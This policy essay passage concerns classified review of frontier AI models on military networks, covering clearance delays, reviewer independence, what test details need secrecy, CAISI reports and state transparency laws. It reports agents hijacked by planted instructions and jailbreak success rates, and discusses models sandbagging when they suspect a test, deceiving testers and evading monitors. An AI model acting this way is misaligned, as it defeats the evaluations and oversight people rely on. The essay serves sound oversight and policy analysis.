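The example has limits. The institute works by agreement with developers, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to impose requirements on them. The institute's access to American models could also depend on the US government. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders do not know whether the unpublished US framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The December report concerned commercial models before release, so it is much weaker evidence of whether a government would let reviewers publish findings about a model on a military network.

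### One cleared review, step by step

The contract papers obtained by The Intercept don't show how often a model on the Pentagon's classified network refuses requests. Suppose a small American nonprofit with no security clearances wants to find out.

The Pentagon is the nonprofit's natural sponsor, but it is also the customer and may not want anyone to count refusals. It can stop the review by doing nothing, or it can agree to sponsor a narrower one, limited, say, to the model's cyber skills. Under Liu's plan, the developer also has to volunteer the model, so either side can prevent the review from starting.

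The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines the organization, including its foreign funding and ties, to decide whether to grant it a facility clearance. It can refuse the clearance or demand changes to the organization's board or finances. The senior manager and the security officer must get personal clearances first, so this step takes at least as long as clearing them.

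From April to June 2026, a new Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 243 days on average, according to DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs. The paperwork to start a case took 20 days, the investigation took 97, and adjudication, the decision on whether to trust the person, took 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days, including 117 for adjudication.

Official reports also contain much shorter times. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, and 40 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret. These figures cover only the investigation, and only the fastest 90% of cases. The council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the previous quarter described similar figures as the fastest in more than a decade. Older statistics may also be unreliable, because the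 GAO, Congress's audit office, found inaccurate or incomplete data in the figures used to oversee the process in 2024.

The 243-day figure applies to the nonprofit. A researcher who applied when Anthropic released Mythos in April would have received a Top Secret clearance around December. AISI had tested Mythos 5.2 by then, 凤凰网科技 reported. If ordinary staff cannot apply until the organization is cleared, the combined wait could exceed a year. Adjudicators can also reject individuals, and losing one specialist out of five may mean dropping part of the study.

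**Secure room and computing.** A government official has to approve the room and the computers before any classified material enters them. The nonprofit could borrow space from an agency or a federal center, but the host would then control the schedule. Even for an established laboratory, Liu allots 12 to 18 staff-years to secure testing systems, compared with 20 to 30 for the evaluations themselves.

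The developer can narrow the review by letting testers send questions to the model without giving them access to its weights. That would be enough to count refusals, but not to find out whether the model was behaving differently because it recognized a test. In principle, special hardware could hide the testers' questions from the developer and the developer's weights from the testers. Anthropic and AISI have tested software for this, but *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that they used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

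The sponsor limits what reviewers can test by deciding which material they need to know. It might let them use invented staff requests but not real questions from analysts or commanders, and the model could refuse the two at different rates. Liu's plan also restricts testing, because the agencies write the benchmarks. If a center noticed a model deceiving its testers during a hacking exercise, it could describe this among the model's limitations, but the order's cyber threshold would not measure it. Brundage's group wants auditors to choose their own measures and to widen an audit when they find something unexpected.

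The reviewers write up the results, and an official can classify even the refusal rate. The reviewers can't make anyone act on the report. In Liu's plan, the NSA director may disagree with the center's findings.

The nonprofit submits a public version for prepublication review. Security officials check it for classified information, and a contracting officer may object to unclassified passages under the contract's disclosure terms. The developer may also have secured a right to remove trade secrets. A slow answer can do as much damage as a refusal, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time the answer arrives.

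With luck, the nonprofit can say in its public summary that the military version refused fewer ordinary requests than the public version, and by roughly how much. Otherwise, it can say only that a review took place. Cleared reviewers should ask for the same right to disclose redactions that METR had at Anthropic, and should do so at the beginning, while the sponsor still wants something from them.

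An FFRDC can skip most of the early steps because its people and buildings already have clearances. According to the council's report, the Department of War takes about two days to accept a worker whom another organization has already vetted. The strongest practical argument for Liu's choice of assessors is that they could feasibly complete a review in 30 days, which almost no nonprofit starting without clearances could do.

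### Sponsors, foreigners and a small pool of experts

The history that makes the federal centers quick also makes them less independent. Liu's argument is convincing about money from developers, but all four centers work for agencies that carry out the order. The NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing center, so people there would be checking the judgment of the agency that pays for their laboratory. By the strict definition, their work would not count as outside scrutiny.

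Liu concedes that the centers are not perfectly insulated but argues that they would still improve on a system in which one agency does everything. That seems right, because if a center wrote that a model exceeded the threshold and the NSA director decided otherwise, an inspector general or a congressional committee could still find the report. But the report would not help if the center had learned which findings its sponsor disliked and avoided making them.

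Other designs address this more directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department, which would separate the testers from the military customer. Commerce is not disinterested either, since it ordered the suspension of two Anthropic models in June. The Federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would instead have an independent body accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies no longer pick their own. Brundage's group suggests that at AAL-3 an oversight body should receive the unredacted reports and be able to inspect the audit itself.

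Citizenship is a harder obstacle, because clearances are almost entirely limited to Americans. Some of the people who designed the audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* probably could not take part in a classified one. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, is Canadian, and several of his co-authors work at Oxford and Cambridge.

The usual answer is to divide the team. Brundage's group suggests showing the most sensitive information to only some of the auditors, on the developer's premises. In a classified review, foreign researchers could write the questions and the scoring software, and cleared colleagues could run the tests. This should work well for counting how often a model refuses requests, but it would work badly for research like the discovery that training a model on insecure code made it hostile on other subjects. That result was a surprise, and researchers needed to look at the details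 to explain it.

There may also be too few cleared Americans with the right skills. Even CISA, which regularly hires for this kind of work, had about 250 prospective employees waiting for clearances in September (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Many AI specialists also own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage's group would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs on a larger team.

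Optimists reply that vetting is getting faster. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes how DCSA uses AI for small decisions, which then go to a human. About 80% of workers can also start their jobs on a preliminary decision, according to the council's report, but only about half of the agencies supplied data, and starting a job does not by itself give access to classified files. But DCSA's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, and faster investigations do not shorten the months that adjudicators take afterward. An agency that wants cleared AI reviewers for next summer's models would have to sponsor them now, before it knows what they will be testing.

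Finally, researchers without clearances cannot repeat a classified test. If the reviewers made a scoring mistake, or asked questions that happened to suit the model, nobody outside could find out. Supporters of cleared review would have several teams check one another. At AAL-4, Brundage's group wants teams that share no staff, tools or data that could be the source of an error. That would catch many mistakes, but it would multiply the demand for cleared reviewers, who are already scarce.

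A cheaper check is to publish the method and let academics apply it to the commercial version of the model. If the two results agreed, the classified one would be more believable. If they disagreed, the public could not tell whether the models differed or one of the teams had made a mistake. This uncertainty is a serious drawback for tests of commercial models, which outsiders could have examined openly. It matters less for a version that exists only on a military network, because no outsider would test it at all without cleared reviewers.

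## Which details need to be secret

Cleared reviewers are scarce and take months to approve, so it matters how much of a model's safety record really needs to be secret. That depends on whether attackers and safety reviewers want the same facts, and mostly they don't. An attacker wants something to use, such as a copy of the model or a working way past its filters, while a reviewer wants to know what the testers tried, what they found, and whether those findings support their conclusion.

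The last column of the table shows whether a delayed, summarized or redacted version would keep most of what the reviewer gains.

| Information | What an attacker gains | What a reviewer gains | Would a limited version do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model, free to run and retrain | Tests of the model's inner workings | Yes, through supervised access instead of a copy |
| Training methods | A shortcut to a rival model | Clues to why a model misbehaves | Partly; a summary may omit the step that matters |
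| Test questions and exploit transcripts | Working attacks, or a chance to train for the test | A check on the scoring, and on whether the model held back | Questions yes, after a delay; transcripts only partly |
| Capability thresholds | Little, though a developer could stop just short | A check that officials treat developers alike | Yes, a definition in words; the exact figure can wait |
| Overall scores | A hint about which model to use | Comparison between models and over time | Unnecessary; the full scores are safe in most cases |
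| Safeguard test results | Weak spots, and methods if the report includes them | Evidence of whether the filters work | Yes, failure rates without the methods |
| Alignment assessments | Little, except how to evade a monitor | Evidence of whether the model deceives people or exceeds its instructions | Yes, with the monitor's details removed |
| Incident reports | Unrepaired flaws and the names of victims | Failures that tests missed | Yes, after repairs |
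| Safety frameworks | Almost nothing | The standard for judging everything else | Only if the redactions are small |
| Names of those with early access | A list of places to break into | Signs of favoritism or conflicts of interest | Partly; criteria and numbers now, names later |

Weights are among the easiest details to keep secret while still allowing outside scrutiny. A reviewer needs to run experiments on them but can do so on the developer's own computers, and hardly anyone who wants outside scrutiny of closed models asks the developer to publish them. Training methods are harder to keep secret without weakening scrutiny. If a model deceives its testers, the reason may lie in how the developer rewarded it during training, and a general summary could easily leave that out. A reviewer who reads the full account at the developer's office can still publish a conclusion, but readers have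 to trust it without seeing the evidence.

Early access is a reasonable ground for keeping partners' names secret. A power company with an unreleased hacking model is an attractive target for attackers, as are the employees who hold its passwords. That danger falls sharply once anyone can buy the same model. Officials could publish the number of partners, their industries and the selection criteria at the start, and the names after general release. But until the names were published, nobody outside could discover that a partner had a financial tie to the official who approved it.

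Secrecy and outside review conflict over exploit transcripts, which record each command a model ran and the reasoning it wrote while attacking a system. The lines that show a reviewer how the model behaved may also show an attacker what to type.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI has already had to make many of these choices. On September 30, 2025, it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.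 With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These safeguard test results help an attacker a little by showing which model to choose. But the announcement gives no instructions for an attack, and it gives a company the information it needs to decide whether to let DeepSeek's model read its email.

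In May, CAISI (2026) published DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores on nine benchmarks, next to those of three American models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, while DeepSeek's model solved about 32%, a figure CAISI estimated from part of the test. CAISI also disclosed the computing limit for each attempt, the software that ran the agents, and how it combined the scores. Its formula is *p* = σ(θ − δ), where *p* is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. By this method, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

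CAISI kept the questions secret in PortBench, its own test of rewriting programs in another language, and this secrecy proved useful. On a well-known public programming test, DeepSeek's model scored 74%, close to the 79% scored by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, which no developer could have trained for, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. DeepSeek's published results placed its model level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind.

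Outsiders could read that finding without seeing any PortBench questions, but they could not check whether the questions were fair. CAISI promised a fuller description later. Private questions can also make results hard to compare over time. When CAISI (2025) measured censorship in another evaluation that December, it used a larger set of questions and warned readers not to compare the scores directly with September's.

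CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), included safeguard results, which the May report lacked. It is dated July 8, a month after officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports, but quotes a company valuation from July 17. It covers a Chinese open-weight model but also lists cyber scores for American models with their outer safety filters off. On ExploitBench, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. CAISI was therefore still publishing American models' cyber scores after Executive Order 14409 called for a classified process to assess the same kind of skill.

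ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon, is public. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, along with the repair for each, and scores how powerful an attack the model can build. The questions are much less dangerous to publish because the flaws have already been repaired.

CAISI gave less detail about its private safeguard tests. For hacking, it said it used 30 clearly malicious requests and tried 30 public jailbreaks, and it listed the general activities involved, including sabotage and evading defenses. For biology, it described the questions only as sensitive and said it graded whether the model answered and in how much detail, without checking accuracy. It still reported that GLM-5.2 answered these questions more often than the American models did, a result readers can use without knowing what CAISI asked.

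### What developers already disclose

American developers also publish a good deal about their models' most dangerous skills. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could no longer rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. The company had come to this conclusion only the night before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later explained how the company had assessed the model against that published threshold.

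When GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that it met the threshold. It said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This finding is very alarming, but it contains no commands or code that an attacker could use. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench.

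A perfect score also shows how quickly a public test stops being useful. The best model in CAISI's July report had scored 57% on CAISI's own version of ExploitBench. Once models solve every problem, the test can no longer rank them, so evaluators have a practical reason to keep a supply of unseen questions.

In June, Anthropic published its reasoning on biology, including its doubts. It treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but judged that the model fell short of the company's higher threshold, which concerns new ones. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cyber tests. Neither of these changes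 in assessment reveals a method, and reviewers would probably want to see both even if they could see nothing else.

Publishing the details of a bad safeguard can also get it changed. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, recounts that Anthropic's system card disclosed a plan to alter some requests and steer the model's answers without telling users, to avoid helping anyone build a frontier model. After heavy criticism, Anthropic dropped the concealment within 48 hours, and users now see when a filter has moved them to a weaker model. Without the disclosure, academics studying Fable's skill at AI research could have measured a deliberately weakened model without knowing it.

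Developers still choose what to include. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, notes that Anthropic did not disclose Mythos 5's size, design, training data or methods. Developers publish scores and judgments but withhold what would help a competitor build the model, which is close to the division in the table.

### How often officials classify too much

Many people who have worked with the classification system doubt that officials reliably classify only the harmful details, which makes government secrecy more of a concern. Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, gathered their estimates for a House hearing (Blanton, 2005). A Defense Department security official put unnecessary classification at "50-50", and the head of the government's oversight office thought it was even higher. Thomas Kean, who led the 9/11 Commission, said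 three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. A former National Security Council official under President Reagan thought that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets.

These are impressions, and other officials had very different ones. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the 1997 report by a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, notes that for over a decade the oversight office had put the unnecessary share at 1% to 10%. The commission doubted that anyone could produce a precise figure. Agencies counted decisions to classify rather than the amount of material, and extrapolated from irregular samples.

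Auditors who examined actual documents got results between the extremes. In 2006 the oversight office checked a sample of records that agencies had withdrawn from public access at the National Archives. It judged 24% of the withdrawals clearly inappropriate and another 12% questionable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006). These records were historical, and secrets become less sensitive with age, so the error rate for new documents may well be lower.

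Inspectors general reviewed more recent documents under a 2010 law. The *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019) from CIGIE, the inspectors general's council, states that 23 of 220 documents at the Defense Department were misclassified or overclassified. At the State Department, the count was one of 34, a telegram whose author had copied the markings from an earlier message although the new text contained nothing secret. The Justice Department's inspector general found no sign of widespread misclassification in its sample (DOJ OIG, 2013).

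Even so, these counts probably miss many documents that were marked correctly but didn't need to be secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* objected that the Defense audit mostly checked whether officials had followed procedure and hardly examined whether the information needed protection.

The record of the government's declassification appeals panel may be more useful for AI. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) reports that through fiscal year 2015 the panel had reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them. It released 694 in full, so about 1,100 still had parts blacked out. People appeal when they expect to win, which inflates the share of successful appeals. But the panel's most common decision was that an agency had withheld too much of a document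 that did contain a secret. The Moynihan commission found a small example in which an intelligence agency classified a memo about a family visiting day because the person who signed it worked under cover. The agency could have left the memo unclassified by omitting the name.

Test reports on AI models are likely to have the same problem, since a few dangerous pages will be mixed in with many harmless ones. Nobody has published an audit of classified AI evaluations, so the actual error rate is unknown. The nearest historical finding comes from a 1970 Defense Department task force, which Goitein (2023) cited in Senate testimony for the Brennan Center. The task force thought the government could usefully cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps as much as 90%. Goitein said overclassification persists because officials face harsh penalties for releasing something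 sensitive, while nobody has faced serious consequences for classifying too much.

In May 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) still described chronic overclassification as an obstacle to sharing intelligence quickly. Correcting a mistake is also slow. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reported that over 1,200 appeals were waiting in August, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. An outsider who challenged the marking on an AI test report would join that queue, and the tested model would probably be off the market before the appeals panel ruled.

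### Time limits from software security

In software security, coordinated disclosure sets publication deadlines that end secrecy without anyone having to appeal. Project Zero, Google's team that looks for software flaws, usually gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker finishes in time, Project Zero allows another 30 days for users to install the fix. The maker gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon has generally allowed 45 days, whether or not a fix exists.

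In July 2025, Project Zero also began announcing each flaw about a week after reporting it to the maker. The notice lists the maker, the product and the deadline, but leaves out the technical details. An AI evaluator could similarly announce at once that a named model's filters had failed, and withhold the jailbreak method until the developer had responded.

Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, sets no such deadlines for the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.

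The comparison with software works best for a closed model's filters, because the developer can change them overnight for every customer. It fails for open-weight models because, as *Security Stress Test* points out, developers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. That paper, the research group FAR.AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, also warns that low-skilled users could reuse one attack text for many harmful requests. Publishing such a text after 90 days would help attackers for as long as anyone ran the model, so there is a good case for withholding it indefinitely and publishing only how often it works.

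A dangerous skill is a different case because no one can repair it as they would a defect. If a model is unusually good at breaking into water-treatment systems, thousands of utilities have to make repairs. Some never will, so a disclosure deadline can't depend on all of them finishing.

Officials could reasonably review a secret capability finding every few months and release it once a comparable open model exists, instead of keeping it secret for the default ten years. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 by mid-June. Keeping Opus 4.6's capabilities secret would therefore have given defenders about four months before attackers had a comparable model with no company monitoring its use. After that, secrecy would mainly have kept defenders from knowing what they faced.

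### A public version of a classified test

The table below shows how an agency might publish a classified cyber evaluation. The model and numbers are invented. The agency describes each redaction, as California's SB 53 generally requires developers to do when they redact their own safety documents.

| Part of the report | What the public reads | What officials removed |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Commercial model, September 3 version, outer filters off, one million tokens of text per task | Hacking tools supplied by an intelligence agency |
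| Tasks | 40 tasks on finding software flaws and 20 on attacking simulated networks, all unpublished | The tasks and the names of the software |
| Scores | 31 of 40 and 6 of 20; the previous model managed 22 and 4 | Results for individual tasks |
| Verdict | Below the threshold for a covered frontier model | The threshold and the margin |
| Behavior | In 9 of the 60 tasks, the model wrote that it might be in a test | Transcripts of its reasoning and commands |
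| Safeguards | Two methods got past the filters when testers switched them on; the developer knows of both | The methods, for 90 days or until repair |
| Secrecy | The official responsible, and a date in four months for reviewing every removal | Nothing |

A customer could use this document to check whether the tested version was the one on sale. An academic could compare the improvement with results on public tests, and a journalist could ask in 90 days whether the developer had repaired the filters.

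If the agency published a report like this for every model, the verdicts would reveal roughly where the threshold lay, because readers could compare the highest score below it with the lowest score above it. Officials would have to accept that or withhold the scores. Accepting it seems better, since a developer that knew the approximate pass mark still wouldn't know the questions.

The model failed 14 of the 20 network tasks, and a reviewer can't tell from the public version whether it was unable to do them or held back because it suspected a test. If it held back, the verdict is wrong and a dangerous model has escaped special handling. The evidence is in the transcripts, which may show the model finding a way into the network, remarking that the setup looked artificial, and stopping. A transcript that showed this would also show readers how to get into the network.

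The agency could narrow the gap by disclosing how many of the nine suspicious remarks came in tasks that the model failed. It could also make the simulated networks more realistic, repeat the test and publish the second score. A large increase would suggest the model had been holding back the first time. If the score barely changed, the model might be incapable, or it might have recognized the second test too. Only someone allowed to read the transcripts could look for evidence of which explanation was right.

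## What state transparency laws can still reach

Federal officials can choose whether to publish a version of a classified test, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to publish some of their own safety documents. By early December 2026, only California's law was in force.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, and an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach". It does not exempt defense contractors as a group, but several provisions allow some secrecy, and one lets a federal contract override the law.

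### What SB 53 requires

The full text, in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model above the 10^26-operation threshold. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must do four main things:

- Publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects its weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
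- Publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report gives the model's intended uses and summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.
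- Report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

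Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and any theft of model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A military chatbot's mistakes in routine staff work fall well outside these definitions.

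The public sees only the framework and the transparency report. California exempts the internal-use summaries and incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, however, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized yearly report on incidents. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which may not exceed $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

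Outsiders can still check a company's conduct against its published documents. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had used OpenAI's own framework to argue that the company broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, but the group did not need a security clearance or an inside source to make its argument.

### Where SB 53 makes room for secrecy

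A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer initially decides which redactions are necessary, and no official has to approve them before publication. The attorney general can later sue over a document that does not comply, and a court could find that the developer removed more than the act allows.

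The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". If admitting that a classified test took place would reveal a secret, the company could leave out the description too. It must keep the unredacted information for five years. Since classified information often stays classified for ten, California's law would let a developer discard an original years before the public could read it.

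The redaction clause covers documents a developer publishes. It does not mention the internal-use summaries or incident reports, which developers send to the state in confidence. To keep classified facts out of those filings, a developer has to rely on federal law, which overrides conflicting state law, or on one of the act's other provisions.

One of these excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to judge whether an activity was lawful, probably without knowing much about the mission. The exclusion also doesn't affect every critical safety incident, because loss of control that injures someone counts as one whether or not it involves a catastrophic risk. By the act's wording, a developer would have to report such an incident even if the armed forces were using the model lawfully.

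California may also accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least substantially equivalent, even if they don't require a report to the state. A developer that chose to follow the federal rules could then report only to federal officials, who might keep the report secret. The unpublished White House framework is unlikely to qualify, because state officials would need to read it before finding it equivalent.

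The most important provision for defense contractors is section 5(d). Under it, a frontier developer's contract with a federal body overrides any part of the act that "strictly conflicts" with the contract's terms.

This clause does not require that the information be classified or that its release would harm anyone, so an ordinary contract term against releasing unclassified information could be enough. An agency and a developer write their own contract, so they could agree to a secrecy term that frees the developer from part of its duty to the state. California might never learn of the term, since the contract may also be secret.

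The word "strictly" narrows the clause. If a contract forbids release without a contracting officer's written approval, the developer can obey both the contract and the act by asking for approval, so a court might find no strict conflict until the officer refused. The Legislature also told courts to interpret the act liberally to further its purposes. No court appears to have ruled on the clause.

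### SB 53 and four kinds of defense work

Suppose a developer sells a model to the public and also supplies it to the Pentagon's classified networks. The public release is a deployment, so the developer must publish the full transparency report. But the report does not have to mention the Pentagon. It must list the "generally applicable" restrictions on using the model, and an exception for one customer is not generally applicable. The developer could publish a ban on some military use without disclosing that a defense contract permits that use, unless the omission made its statements about catastrophic risk misleading, which the act forbids.

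If that model escaped its operators' control on the classified network and injured someone, the developer would have to report the incident, but most of the details would probably be classified. The developer could not send those details to state officials who lack clearances. It might still be able to report the date and the fact that it had lost control of a model, if a federal official agreed that these were unclassified.

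A developer that fine-tunes a version of its model for the Pentagon alone must still issue a transparency report if it has "substantially modified" the model. The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and it has no exception for government customers. But each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial, so a company that set a high bar could treat a version trained to refuse fewer requests as a minor change.

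If a report was due, the company could redact much of it or invoke section 5(d). Even from a heavily redacted report, the public could learn that a separate version existed, when the developer delivered it, and whether outsiders tested it. If the Pentagon did the fine-tuning itself, the developer would not have deployed a modified version and would probably owe no new report.

The act's definition of "deploy" excludes access given primarily for developing or evaluating a model, so testing by CAISI or the NSA before release does not trigger a transparency report. When the developer later releases the model, it must disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. The act does not define "third-party evaluator", but government testers seem to fit the term, so the public should at least learn that they took part.

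Whether the public learns the result of a government test depends on the developer's framework. The developer has to summarize the results of assessments it conducted under that framework. If the framework treats a government test as part of the developer's own risk assessment, the result belongs in the report, subject to redaction. A developer could avoid reporting the result by leaving government testing out of its framework.

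Trusted partners who get a covered model early are in a different position from testers. A power company that uses an unreleased model to find flaws in its own systems is evaluating its own software rather than the model. On this reading, the developer owes its transparency report when the partners get access, which may be weeks or months before the public does. The partners' names could stay secret, but anyone could read a summary of the risks while the model was still in limited release. A developer might answer that its partners are mainly there to evaluate the model, which would be more convincing if they had to report on how it behaved.

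In the last case, the developer's cleared staff use an unreleased model to write software for a classified contract and hand over only the finished program. No third party gets the model, so the company owes no transparency report. Its framework must still cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the company must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks. The exclusion for federal activity probably does not exempt the company, because the staff work for it.

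The company would have to leave classified details out of the summary. The state might lose little information as a result, because a model that evades its monitors on a secret project will often do the same in ordinary work, where the company can describe it freely. But if the behavior had appeared only on the secret project, the state might learn nothing about it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

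New York's RAISE Act was originally stronger, requiring a yearly independent audit and requiring developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's.

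The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains neither the audit nor the right to unredacted protocols. The maximum penalties also fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the law as part of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three states' laws as similar enough to form a de facto national standard. The three laws have nearly identical redaction clauses, but they differ on who can see the redacted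 material and on what happens when a federal contract conflicts with the law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Express right to see unredacted documents | None | None | The auditor, but not the state |
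| Federal incident rules as a substitute | Allowed; no copy to the state | Allowed; the state gets copies of reports | Allowed only if federal rules also require similar audits |
| Clause yielding to federal contracts | Yes | No | No |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect national security or trade secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, forbid notes and copies, and demand confidentiality. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general gets only the redacted copy, and so will see less than the private auditor.

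Illinois cannot give its auditors security clearances. If a redaction covers classified information, federal law bars the developer from showing it to an uncleared auditor. But the auditor must describe the kind of information it reviewed, so a careful report could disclose that something was missing. Auditors have a much stronger claim to see trade secrets. They may also have a good claim to see unclassified contract information, because a developer in Illinois cannot rely on a clause like California's section 5(d).

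Illinois also has the strictest conditions for accepting federal rules in place of its own. The federal rules must require independent audits, so a classified NSA test would not qualify by itself. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly is looser on this point and would let some developers meet one of its requirements through an agreement with a federal agency.

New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A military version built in California and run on a classified network in Virginia might fall outside it. But New York's new oversight office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could restore some of what lawmakers removed.

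The European Union's AI Act excludes military work more directly. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The act still covers a general-purpose model that its developer also sells to European businesses, and developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks. A version that only a military uses would be exempt. SB 53 has no such exclusion, so on paper it reaches further than the European law, although section 5(d) may remove much of that difference.

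### What an attorney general can obtain

SB 53 requires developers to keep their unredacted originals but does not expressly let California's attorney general inspect them. The attorney general would have to use general powers, such as issuing an investigative subpoena or demanding evidence in a lawsuit. These can reach trade secrets, which a judge can protect with a confidentiality order.

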